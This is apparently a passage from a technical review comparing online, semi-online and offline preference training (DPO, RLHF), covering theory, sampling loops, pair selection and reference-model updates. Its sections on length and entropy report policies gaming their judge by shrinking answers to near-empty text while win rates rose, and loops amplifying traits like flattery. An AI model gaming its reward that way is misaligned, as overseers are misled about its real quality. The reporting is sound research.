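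The evidence against data variety as the explanation also weakened with larger policies. Tang and colleagues increased the policy to 3 billion and then 11 billion parameters, keeping the same proxy judge. On two of the three datasets, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled pairs narrowed considerably. The gap between online training and the ordinary offline dataset narrowed more slowly. Timing therefore mattered most for small policies with a contrastive loss. All these models are small by current standards, so how much timing matters for a modern model is an open question.

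### Why better classifiers were not better writers

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also act as a judge by picking the response with the higher log-ratio. Tang and colleagues asked whether online training works better because a separate judge is more accurate than such a policy. The proxy judges were more accurate, at 70–90% on their training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But among the offline policies, higher accuracy didn't go with a higher win rate. The online policies wrote the best responses despite scoring below 50% on the same pairs.

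In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a policy ranked its pairs correctly but still wrote badly. A policy can also improve its writing while ranking a pair wrongly. Suppose the reference model gives each response in a stored pair a probability of 0.01, and a policy lowers the chosen one to 0.004 and the rejected one to 0.005. The policy ranks this pair wrongly, but if it has also moved half of its probability from a mediocre answer to a good one, it writes much better than before.

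The measurements fit this explanation. The probability of the dataset's chosen responses fell in every experiment, most of all in the offline runs. Online training uses responses that the policy currently writes, so each update directly changes its likely output. The pairs change as the policy changes, so the policy never has to become good at classifying a fixed set. None of the policies, including the online ones, could rank their own samples significantly better than chance. An ideal policy would rank its samples very well, so all of these policies were far from ideal.

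These results rule out the policy's own accuracy as the explanation. Training with an accurate judge may still work better than training directly on the raw comparisons, and Swamy and colleagues investigate this possibility.

### When the two routes give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues begin with a theorem that says online training should have no advantage. Reward model training and DPO both fit scores to the recorded choices, and DPO's scores have the form $\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y)$, where $\ell_\theta$ is the policy's log-ratio. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring functions, both methods maximise the same likelihood over the same set. They therefore find the same scores, up to a constant for each prompt:

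$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}(x,y) + c(x)$$

The formula behind DPO gives the optimal policy for this reward a log-ratio of $\hat r/\beta$ minus a constant, so reinforcement learning produces the DPO policy again.

The theorem holds for any amount of data and any coverage, but it requires exact optimisation at both stages and a policy network that can represent the best-fitting policies. If several solutions fit the data equally well, both methods have the same set of solutions, but two actual runs may pick different ones.

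The experiments come close to these conditions. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout. The policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same human comparisons. For what they call online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from a model, ranked them with the reward model, and paired the highest with the lowest. They generated all the pairs before training, so in this report's terminology the method is offline training on self-generated pairs, or one round of iterative DPO when it follows an earlier DPO run.

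A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the following win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | Pythia 1.4B (%) | Pythia 2.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on human comparisons, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO on human comparisons, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| DPO on the starting model's summaries, ranked by the reward model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
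| One pass of DPO on human comparisons, then one round on the resulting model's summaries | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The extra training steps don't explain the difference. DPO on the starting model's summaries took as many steps as one pass on the human comparisons, and the last row matches two passes.

### Explanations that Swamy and colleagues reject

Swamy and colleagues object that Tang and colleagues' conclusion, that on-policy sampling itself is what matters, doesn't identify a mechanism. They then consider several.

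One explanation is that online training keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as Song and colleagues' coverage theorem suggests. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap. They point out that adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the gap, that SimPO, which has no reference model, also does well on benchmarks, and that their own runs use the same penalty online and offline. The last argument is weak because, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, the penalty in the DPO loss works properly only on the policy's current responses, so the same formula can keep one run closer to the reference model than another.

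Nearly tripling the number of prompts for self-generated pairs raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. These small gains give little support to another possible explanation, that redundant examples make the problem easier to solve, much as extra digits make a sudoku easier even when the original ones determine the answer.

Training a reward model still helps when the responses come from one model instead of many different sources, as in the human dataset. Swamy and colleagues tested this because reward models might make better use of varied responses. They built a narrower dataset in which the 1.4B starting model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose the better one. DPO on these pairs reached 56.8%. Training a reward model on them and using it to rank new summaries from the starting model gave 58.8%, and a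 round on summaries from the DPO model gave 65.2%.

In the comparison that produced the 58.8% result, the starting model wrote the summaries in both conditions, and the reward model's advantage was only 2.0 points, compared with 6.4 points in the main experiment. That is about the standard error of a win rate measured on 600 prompts, the number used here. Much of the original difference may therefore come from who wrote the summaries. The further rise to 65.2% is harder to dismiss, but this experiment has no run with two passes of DPO to match the extra training.

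Swamy and colleagues found that separate reward models generalised better than DPO policies, both at predicting held-out human choices and at picking the best of several new summaries. They removed the reference model from DPO to test whether it caused the gap in prediction, but this closed only part of the gap. The difference in generalisation still needs an explanation, because both networks started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same data.

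### Judging may be simpler to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues attribute the benefit of fresh samples to a generation-verification gap, meaning that recognising a good response is simpler than producing one. In their maze example, a model that judges routes only needs to learn that good routes reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy that finds the way needs the right direction at every point.

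Language models face a similar difference. A reward model reads a finished response and gives it one score. A policy chooses one token at a time, and each choice has to take account of how the response might continue. Under the ideal policy, the value of a partial response $p$ is

$$q(x,p) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,p)}\Big[\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\Big]$$

where the average is over all the ways the reference model might complete $p$. Even if $r$ is a simple function, $q$ can be complicated. DPO has to learn something equivalent to $q$ directly from the comparisons.

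Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. Swamy and colleagues therefore propose that a reward model usually learns a fairly simple scoring rule, even if its network could represent complicated ones. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is best under that rule. Together, these two steps search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

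The benefit of fresh samples is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits how much information is available from the comparisons but doesn't guarantee that a learner extracts it all. The reward model in effect assumes that preferences follow a simple rule. If they do, a learner can extract more from the same comparisons, and sampling provides the computation that turns the rule into a policy.

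Experiments with reward model size provide some support for this explanation. When Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of up to 25 summaries from a 6.9B policy, much smaller reward models did almost as well as one the same size as the policy. Larger reward models also didn't help a 1.4B policy.

If the hypothesis is right, online training should also have no advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which require hardly any planning. DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and a further round with a reward model reached 23.2%. They also tried ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary that the model isn't given. Predicting the score exactly would require the reference summary, and a model with access to it could copy it. DPO scored 0.354, a further round scored 0.352,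 and a second pass of ordinary DPO scored 0.358.

Both results match the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers the two-word ones better. With ROUGE-L, a reward model has no access to the hidden reference, so it is likely to be a poor judge, and under any of the explanations a poor judge would not help much.

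The case against the hypothesis would be stronger if online training had a clear advantage on a task where judging really is as complex as writing, with a judge that had learned the task well. It would also be stronger if the advantage persisted with practically unlimited comparisons, because enough data should determine the policy without a reward model. When Swamy and colleagues varied the dataset size, the gap stayed at roughly 10–12 points. They argue that this is compatible with their account, since the reward model may learn a more complicated rule as the data grows, and that the dataset is still far too small for the gap to close. They may be right, but that makes the prediction hard to test with a dataset anyone can afford to collect.

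### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

The equivalence theorem assumes that the networks can represent what they need to learn. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when they can't. They first assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measure each policy by the true reward minus the KL penalty:

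| | The policy class contains the ideal policy | The policy class lacks the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| **The reward model class contains the true reward** | RLHF and DPO both reach the ideal policy | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and online DPO can't always catch up |
| **The reward model class lacks the true reward** | DPO is at least as good as RLHF | Either can win; if the two classes are equivalent, RLHF and DPO tie and online DPO can beat both |

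When the reward is correct but the policy class is limited, RLHF optimises for the highest-scoring policy in that class. DPO fits the policy that best predicts the comparisons, which may not be the highest-scoring one. When the policy is capable but the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises the wrong reward. DPO avoids this problem because it trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

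Online DPO in this analysis gets its labels from the true preferences, not from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. Its advantage when both classes are limited therefore involves new judgements, and doesn't explain why fresh samples help without them. Comparing RLHF with offline DPO is more relevant because both use the same preference data.

Shi and colleagues also give a precise example of Swamy and colleagues' idea by proving that a reward model can need less data than DPO. In the example, each response has two tokens, and the part of the reward that the models must learn depends on only $k$ of $d$ possible features. A reward model can use this to reach a squared error of order $k \log d / n$ with $n$ comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is large. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so the reward model's error is smaller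 by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants.

DPO does worse because the value of the first token includes an average over what the reference model might write next. That average can depend on all the features, even though the reward depends on only a few. But the example is narrow, because the fast rate requires an estimator that searches for the best small set of features, and the computationally efficient alternative has a weaker guarantee.

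Shi and colleagues ran experiments with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and the results agreed with the theory. They limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when the reward model was perfect and the policy was limited, but worse when the reward model was limited, whether or not the policy was also limited. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models learned preferences better than DPO, especially when data was scarce. A reward model therefore helps only if it is good enough, and making it too small can remove its advantage.

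### Whether the explanations conflict

Tang and colleagues reject coverage as an explanation, while Kim and colleagues say that improving coverage makes on-policy DPO fast, but the two groups studied different things. Tang and colleagues tested the coverage of a shuffled pool of everything an online run had produced. Kim and colleagues analyse how the sampler's coverage changes from one update to the next. The shuffled pool exists only because an online run had already gone through that process, so testing it can't show whether the process was useful.

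The shuffling experiment reveals an effect of training order that the theory omits. In Kim and colleagues' linear model, fitting DPO to a pool of pairs is a form of logistic regression, so the best fit doesn't depend on the order of the pairs. But order can matter a great deal for a real network trained with a limited number of gradient steps.

The findings of Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues are harder to reconcile. The shuffled pairs carried the same labels as the online run, so they should have worked about as well if the benefit came only from a reward model's labels. With IPO and a small policy, they mostly didn't. If the benefit came only from constantly refreshing the pairs, a single batch of summaries from the starting model should have had no advantage over another fixed dataset with similar responses. The 2.0-point difference with GPT-4o's labels is too small to show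 whether it did.

Most plausibly, a reward model can get more out of a limited set of comparisons, and fresh pairs also keep training focused on what the policy currently writes. Separating these two effects would require an experiment that varies the judge and the order of the pairs independently, keeps the same writer throughout, and uses policies much larger than those tested so far.

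## Running a loop of sampling, judging and training

To get fresh preference pairs, a developer has to repeatedly sample responses, judge them and train on the results. Three papers from 2024 established how to do this with DPO. Guo and colleagues introduced online AI feedback, which uses a separate language model as the judge. In the self-rewarding language models of Yuan and colleagues, the model being trained also judges its own responses. *RLHF Workflow*, by Dong, Xiong and colleagues, provides a complete open recipe in which a reward model trained on public data replaces human judges.

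Most versions of the loop have the same steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample K responses to each prompt from the generating copy of the model.
3. Score or compare the responses with the judge.
4. Form preference pairs, and skip any prompt that yields none.
5. Update the policy on the pairs, here with the DPO loss.
6. After every $s$ updates, copy the policy's weights to the generating copy, and decide whether to move the reference model as well.
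7. Test the policy on held-out prompts at intervals, and stop when it no longer improves.

### Prompts, samples and scores

The choice of prompts affects which abilities the loop improves and which it harms. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems and on user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Online training on the user requests alone lowered the model's accuracy on Math500, a benchmark of competition problems, from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on a mixture of both raised it to 57.3% and gave slightly better results on open-ended instructions than training on user requests alone. When the model was trained on one kind of prompt and then the other, its Math500 accuracy was 33.3% with mathematics first and 54.7% with user requests first.

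The prompts also have to suit the judge. For mathematics, the judge was a program that compares the model's final answer with a known one and treats 2/4 and 1/2 as equal. Such a program can't check a proof, so Lanchantin and colleagues removed proof questions. They also removed multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without useful reasoning, and synthetic problems, whose reference answers may be wrong. About 261,000 problems remained. The instruction-following runs used only 1,000 prompts. With 32 prompts per update and 1,500 updates, each prompt was used about 48 times.

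Sampling has two main settings, the temperature and the number of responses. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower one concentrates them on the most likely words. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled at 1.0, while Dong and colleagues drew half of the responses at 1.0 and half at 0.7 to vary them. Sampling more responses per prompt makes it more likely that the set contains both a good and a bad one, but the benefit levels off. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained with GRPO on mathematics, the model scored 55.7% on Math500 with 4 responses per prompt, 58.1% with 8 and 57.6% with 12.

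Judging also takes more compute as the number of responses grows. A reward model scores eight responses in eight passes, but a judge that compares two at a time needs 28 comparisons to cover every pair. Dong and colleagues used a reward model partly for this reason, although their pairwise judge was more accurate on reasoning. A reward model's numerical score also makes it easy to subtract a penalty for length.

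### Forming pairs

With a reward model, developers usually pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. This is simple, and the judge is less likely to have the order wrong when the gap in scores is wide. A judge that only marks answers right or wrong can't rank the correct ones, so Lanchantin and colleagues drew one correct and one incorrect answer at random. They found no substantial difference when they instead paired every correct answer with every incorrect one.

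Some prompts give no usable pair because all the answers are correct or all are wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that K samples include both kinds is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

With eight samples, the chance of getting both a correct and an incorrect answer is 99% for a problem that the policy solves half the time, 34% for one it solves 95% of the time, and 8% for one it solves 99% of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped prompts whose samples were all correct or all incorrect, which made up roughly half of each mathematics batch. Training therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, and the number of usable pairs changes as the policy improves.

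Drawing more samples per prompt doesn't necessarily make best-against-worst pairs better for training. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew between 5 and 200 responses per prompt from four starting models based on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then ran one round of DPO. As the number of samples grew, results on AlpacaEval 2.0 fluctuated or fell.

They then tested all 21 pairs of seven positions in the distribution of scores, including the best, the worst and the mean. The best results usually came from rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the mean instead of the very worst one. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing such a response with a chosen one two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the best with the worst. Using a narrow gap did much more harm than rejecting the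 worst response. When the rejected response was only one standard deviation below the same chosen one, the win rate was 34.6%.

Best-against-worst pairs also gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues consider a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses is probably obviously bad, and the policy gains little from learning to avoid text it almost never writes. Their practical rule is to choose the best of all the samples and reject the worst of five random ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five averages 1.2 standard deviations below the mean and the worst of 200 about 2.7, so the rule keeps extreme failures out of most pairs while still giving a clear contrast.

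*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows a related trade-off in training reward models. The chance that the best of N responses falls in the top tenth of the model's output is $1 - 0.9^N$, which is 41% for 5 responses and 99.5% for 50. A larger N gives clearer contrasts, but the pairs rarely compare two middling responses, so a reward model learns little about how to rank them. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when generating responses is the bottleneck. Their theory doesn't cover training the policy itself.

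### Active selection of pairs

A developer with a limited number of labels could use them on the pairs that seem most informative. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in online DPO against picking pairs at random. The active method first selects the prompts for which the policy is least certain what to write, then selects the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest gap between their log-ratios. Both methods had the same number of labels and ran for 625 updates. The judge used in training then compared each policy's responses with the starting model's.

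| Policy and task | Judge | Win rate with random pairs (%) | Win rate with active selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmlessness | Skywork, a strong reward model | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness | Skywork | 73.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general instructions | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
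| Gemma 2B, harmlessness | Beaver, a safety reward model | 54.9 | 75.9 |

Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Active selection also gave no consistent improvement for the same number of labels, so these results don't support using it even when labels are expensive.

The last row is an exception. Gemma 2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on seven general benchmarks with random pairs, while its accuracy barely changed with active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent fragile models from collapsing. The evidence is thin, because each average covers only three runs and one failed run can dominate it. The opposite happened with Llama 3.2 3B on general instructions with a weak reward model, where the active runs lost an average of 9.4 points and the random ones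 gained 1.1. Random selection is the sensible default for now, although the study covers only one active method and no model above 7 billion parameters.

### Updating the policy

The plain DPO loss is hard to improve on in this setting. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from adding a term, recommended in earlier work, that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Combining DPO with GRPO made no substantial difference either.

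Stability was a bigger problem, because their DPO runs often diverged suddenly. Increasing ε, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, reduced these collapses. Adam divides each gradient by an estimate of its recent size plus ε, so when the gradients are close to zero and ε is tiny, noise can produce steps as large as a real signal would. The larger ε also slowed learning, but a higher learning rate can compensate for that.

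In a loop with a few long rounds, the developer must also choose whether to start each round from the starting model and train it on all the pairs collected so far, or to continue from the latest policy. Dong and colleagues continued from the latest policy, which halved their training time with no loss of performance that they could detect.

### How often to refresh the generator

Lanchantin and colleagues test the refresh interval most directly. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the instruction-following responses, and the answer-checking program scored the mathematics responses. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4; scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, judged by GPT-4o; and accuracy on Math500. The instruction-following and mathematics results come from separate runs.

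| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard | Math500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO ($s = \infty$) | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | unstable | unstable | 58.9 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 49.8 | – |
| Online DPO ($s = 1$) | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

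Offline DPO achieved a little under half of the online gain on AlpacaEval and a little over half on Math500. Refreshing every ten updates instead of every update achieved 97% of the online gain on AlpacaEval. On Math500, the semi-online runs were within the margin of error of the online run, even with a refresh only every hundred updates. This fits the shuffling experiment of Tang and colleagues, in which slightly out-of-date pairs worked as well as new ones.

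The results don't support one interval for every task. An interval of 100 was unstable for instruction following, where 32 updates already covered all the prompts. On Arena-Hard, an interval of 5 matched online training, but an interval of 10 fell clearly short. GRPO was ahead of DPO on Arena-Hard and behind on AlpacaEval, so neither algorithm was clearly better.

Since the model also generated the offline pairs itself, the gap measures the effect of how recently the responses were sampled, not of which model wrote them. The instruction-following runs are the better test of this because all the DPO runs there used the same fixed reference model. In the mathematics runs, the reference model was updated during semi-online and online training but not during offline training, which may explain part of that gap. For instruction following, some of the online gain may also come from new information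 in the reward model's scores, since the reward model had been trained on other data.

All these runs start from one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the standard errors for mathematics come from repeated sampling of finished models, not repeated training. The instruction-following results rely on automatic evaluators, and the measured gain varies between them. On AlpacaEval, online training raised the win rate by 56 points with GPT-4 as the judge, but by only 31 points, from 32.0% to 62.8%, with GPT-4o.

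Other work gives some support for updating the generator less often. Lanchantin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which semi-online DPO could outperform online DPO when the reference model was updated more often. *CoRe* (2026), which describes a model that rewrites queries for a large video search service, refreshes the generator only once per phase of training. Copying the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model takes seconds, but the time adds up over tens of thousands of updates a week. Longer intervals between updates also let the generator run in parallel with training.

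### Moving the reference model

A fixed reference model penalises the policy's total departure from where it began. If the reference model moves with the policy, the penalty covers only the departure since the last move. Suppose that the judge's scores $r$ never change and that each round reaches the ideal policy. The first round turns the starting model $\pi_0$ into a policy proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$. If this policy becomes the reference model for the second round, that round multiplies its probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again. After $T$ rounds,

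$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{T}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

If each round reached the ideal policy, three rounds with β at 0.1, updating the reference model after each, would produce the same policy as training against a fixed reference model with β at 0.033. In practice, rounds stop before reaching the ideal policy, but each update of the reference model still weakens the penalty. With enough rounds, the policy can concentrate on whatever the judge scores highest.

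Updating the reference model during training can make training more stable. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO with a fixed reference model was prone to collapse into very short answers, and its reward on held-out problems fell. Updating the reference model whenever the generator received new weights prevented this. For instruction following, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed, as Dong and colleagues did in their recipe.

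### Choosing when to stop

The last policy isn't always the best, so Dong and colleagues keep the policy from every round and choose among them with a validation set. Lanchantin and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest length-corrected reward on about 470 held-out prompts. Using held-out prompts guards against overfitting to the training prompts, but the score comes from the reward model used in training, so it can't be used to detect that model's mistakes.

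Benchmarks can mislead in the same way. Dong and colleagues had a policy with an AlpacaEval win rate of 44.8%, compared with 31.3% for their final model, but the higher-scoring policy did significantly worse on academic tests. They chose the final model by having people evaluate its responses to randomly chosen prompts.

### Changes in length and entropy

Average response length is the easiest warning sign to monitor, and it can move in either direction. In the instruction-following runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Dong and colleagues countered this kind of bias by subtracting 0.001 from the score for every character. Average length on Arena-Hard fell from 656 to 382, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. The Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1 to 22.1, perhaps because that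 evaluation didn't correct for length.

Short responses can also be a warning sign. Early in the mathematics runs, the model's shorter answers were more likely to be correct, and in the unstable runs the policy exploited this by producing extremely short ones. Checking only the win rate can miss even a complete collapse in length. Oh and colleagues report that Gemma 2B's average response shrank from 206 characters to zero within 500 updates while its win rate according to the training judge rose above 70%.

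Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next words. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, it fell sharply in every semi-online and online run, with both DPO and GRPO, even when response length was stable. It did not fall with offline DPO, but that measurement used responses from the frozen generator, so it could have missed a fall in the policy's entropy. Entropy declined less in the instruction-following experiments.

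If entropy is so low that the policy writes nearly the same answer eight times, the judge has little to compare, and more prompts are skipped because they yield no usable pair. Lanchantin and colleagues tried rewarding higher entropy directly but found it difficult to keep entropy stable throughout training. A rise in the share of skipped prompts could mean either that the policy has mastered the problems or that its answers have become too alike, so the share is worth recording alongside entropy.

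### Noisy labels over several rounds

Wrong labels can do more damage in a loop than in a single round, because the policy trained on them generates the next round's responses and may also become the next reference model. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on helpfulness prompts and reversed a random share of the labels. After each round, the latest policy became the reference model. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred the policy's responses to the starting model's.

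| Labels reversed | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

The 10% and 30% rows are the most informative because the third round undoes some or all of the second round's gain even though most of the labels are still right. With 10% of labels reversed, the win rate on prompts from a different dataset fell even more, from 57.4% to 51.1%. Fu and Xue also treat the decline with 70% reversed as a sign of accumulating noise, but most of those labels mark the worse response as better, so the policy is being trained to produce worse responses.

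Their remedy is to use a weighted average of the parameters of all earlier policies as the reference model. This raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4% with 10% of labels reversed, and from 63.9% to 70.8% with none reversed, so the benefit isn't specific to noise. The study is small, covers only one model, and doesn't include a comparison with a fixed reference model, which would be a simpler remedy.

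Random reversals are also easier to handle than the errors of a real judge, which tend to repeat. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a weak judge that works well on offline data. In an online loop, policies trained with this judge did much worse than those trained with a dedicated reward model. The policy's new responses differed from the offline ones, and the paper suggests that such a judge would need continual updating.

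### Traits that grow from round to round

A loop can also strengthen a trait that nobody intended. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied whether a trait grows when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. In their DPO experiments, they first trained Qwen3 4B on 100 pairs that gave it a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. In each later round, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. No judge compared the responses, so the experiment represents an extreme case in which users always prefer the newest model.

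When each round continued from the previous round's weights, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew reliably across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and a general tendency toward harmful advice hardly grew. Traits also grew when the rejected responses came from the model two rounds back. The responses mostly stayed coherent, according to an automatic judge's scores, although sentences became much shorter in some runs.

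When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The trait still grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each round, and it stopped growing after the second round. Roe and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of rounds that build on one another. Their experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because restarting the policy also reset the reference model. Most rounds also used only 40 to 160 pairs, and longer rounds might rebuild more of the trait even after a restart.

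Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own outputs rarely had this effect. In the experiments that trained models on their predecessors' documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Supervised fine-tuning copies the previous model imperfectly, while each of these DPO rounds pushes the policy further from the original model.

These findings complicate the decision to continue from the latest policy, as Dong and colleagues did to halve their training time. Their benchmarks showed no harm but didn't measure traits of this kind. An ordinary judge may consistently favour flattery, exaggerated positivity or excessive hedging, even though it won't always prefer the newest model, and the loop could then strengthen the favoured trait in every round. Roe and colleagues advise developers to track such traits. They used 12 open-ended questions for each trait, few enough to repeat after every round.

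## Choosing between the model's own responses and other models' responses

A model that trains only on its own responses can learn only from answers it already sometimes writes. Responses from other models may include better answers, and public datasets offer them for free. But the model being trained may rarely write similar ones, and differences in style between authors can distort what it learns. Which source works better depends on the starting model, the task and how the preference pairs combine the two sources. Below, "external" responses are those written by other models or people.

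### How the starting model changes the answer

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with two rounds of DPO. Each round used either external responses from UltraFeedback or two new responses per prompt, sampled from the model itself at the start of the round. Both sets used the same prompts, and PairRM, a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters, labelled them. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already had preference training, while Zephyr 7B and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 had only had supervised fine-tuning. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

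| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct (%) | Zephyr 7B (%) | Phi-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| External | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| External | External | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| External | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | External | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 gained three times as much from training on its own responses as on external ones. Zephyr gained more from external responses at first, but after a round of training on them, its own responses became far more useful. Phi-2's performance barely changed or got worse. Some of Zephyr's first-round gain may come from length, since its average response grew from 824 to 1,903 characters after training on external data, but only to 1,278 after training on its own. The win rates correct for length, but imperfectly.

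Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model rarely writes responses the judge rates highly, so it learns little from comparing its own responses and needs varied examples. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model already writes reasonable responses and benefits most from high-quality examples.

They tested this by training Zephyr on responses from Llama 3. GPT-4 Turbo preferred these to UltraFeedback's chosen responses 59% of the time, but training on them in the first round raised Zephyr only to 13.5%, about the same as training on its own responses, so better responses were not enough. After a first round on UltraFeedback, training on Llama 3's responses raised Zephyr to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for more UltraFeedback data and 33.3% for Zephyr's own responses. Llama 3 still scored slightly higher than Zephyr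 on AlpacaEval at that point, so response quality alone doesn't explain why Zephyr improved more from its own responses.

The claim about variety is less well supported. Sun and colleagues measure diversity as the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. This reflects contrast within pairs more than the range of answers across the dataset, so UltraFeedback may have helped Zephyr because it pairs strong responses with weak ones.

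### The boundary test

Sun and colleagues also propose a test to decide which source a model needs:

1. Take about 2,000 prompts for which the external dataset has two responses each.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Have the judge compare each of the policy's responses with each external one, which takes four comparisons per prompt.
4. Calculate the share of comparisons that the policy's responses win. Train on the policy's own responses if the share is above one half, and on external ones if it is below.

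They estimate that this takes about 3.2% of the compute needed for one pass of DPO training on the full dataset. The paper's formula swaps the two counts, but its algorithm and results use the share that the policy wins.

The test is based on an ideal model that gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the judge's score. The better source is the one whose probabilities rank responses more like the judge's scores do. Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than it gives the other source's, so they can measure agreement with the judge by counting how often each source's response scores higher. The assumption held in 84–97% of comparisons for the policies, but nobody can check it for the many models behind UltraFeedback. In practice, the test measures which source's responses the judge scores higher. It doesn't measure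 variety, even though variety is supposed to matter most in the first stage.

The test identified the better source in eight of nine cases for the three models, and in all six cases for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, which a 2026 revision added. Eight of the 15 differences between sources were under two points, which makes this record less impressive. The results support the idea that the starting model matters, but the evidence that models pass through two stages comes largely from Zephyr, the only model that crossed from one stage to the other.

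The test's one miss came after Zephyr had trained on its own responses. The score of 0.58 favored using more of them, but external data helped more. GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length, preferred Zephyr's responses to UltraFeedback's only 46% of the time, so a better judge might have given the right recommendation. The test also can't predict unstable training. With the SLiC loss, Llama 3 scored 0.66 after a round of training on external data, but training on its own responses then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

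### Different tasks and mixed data

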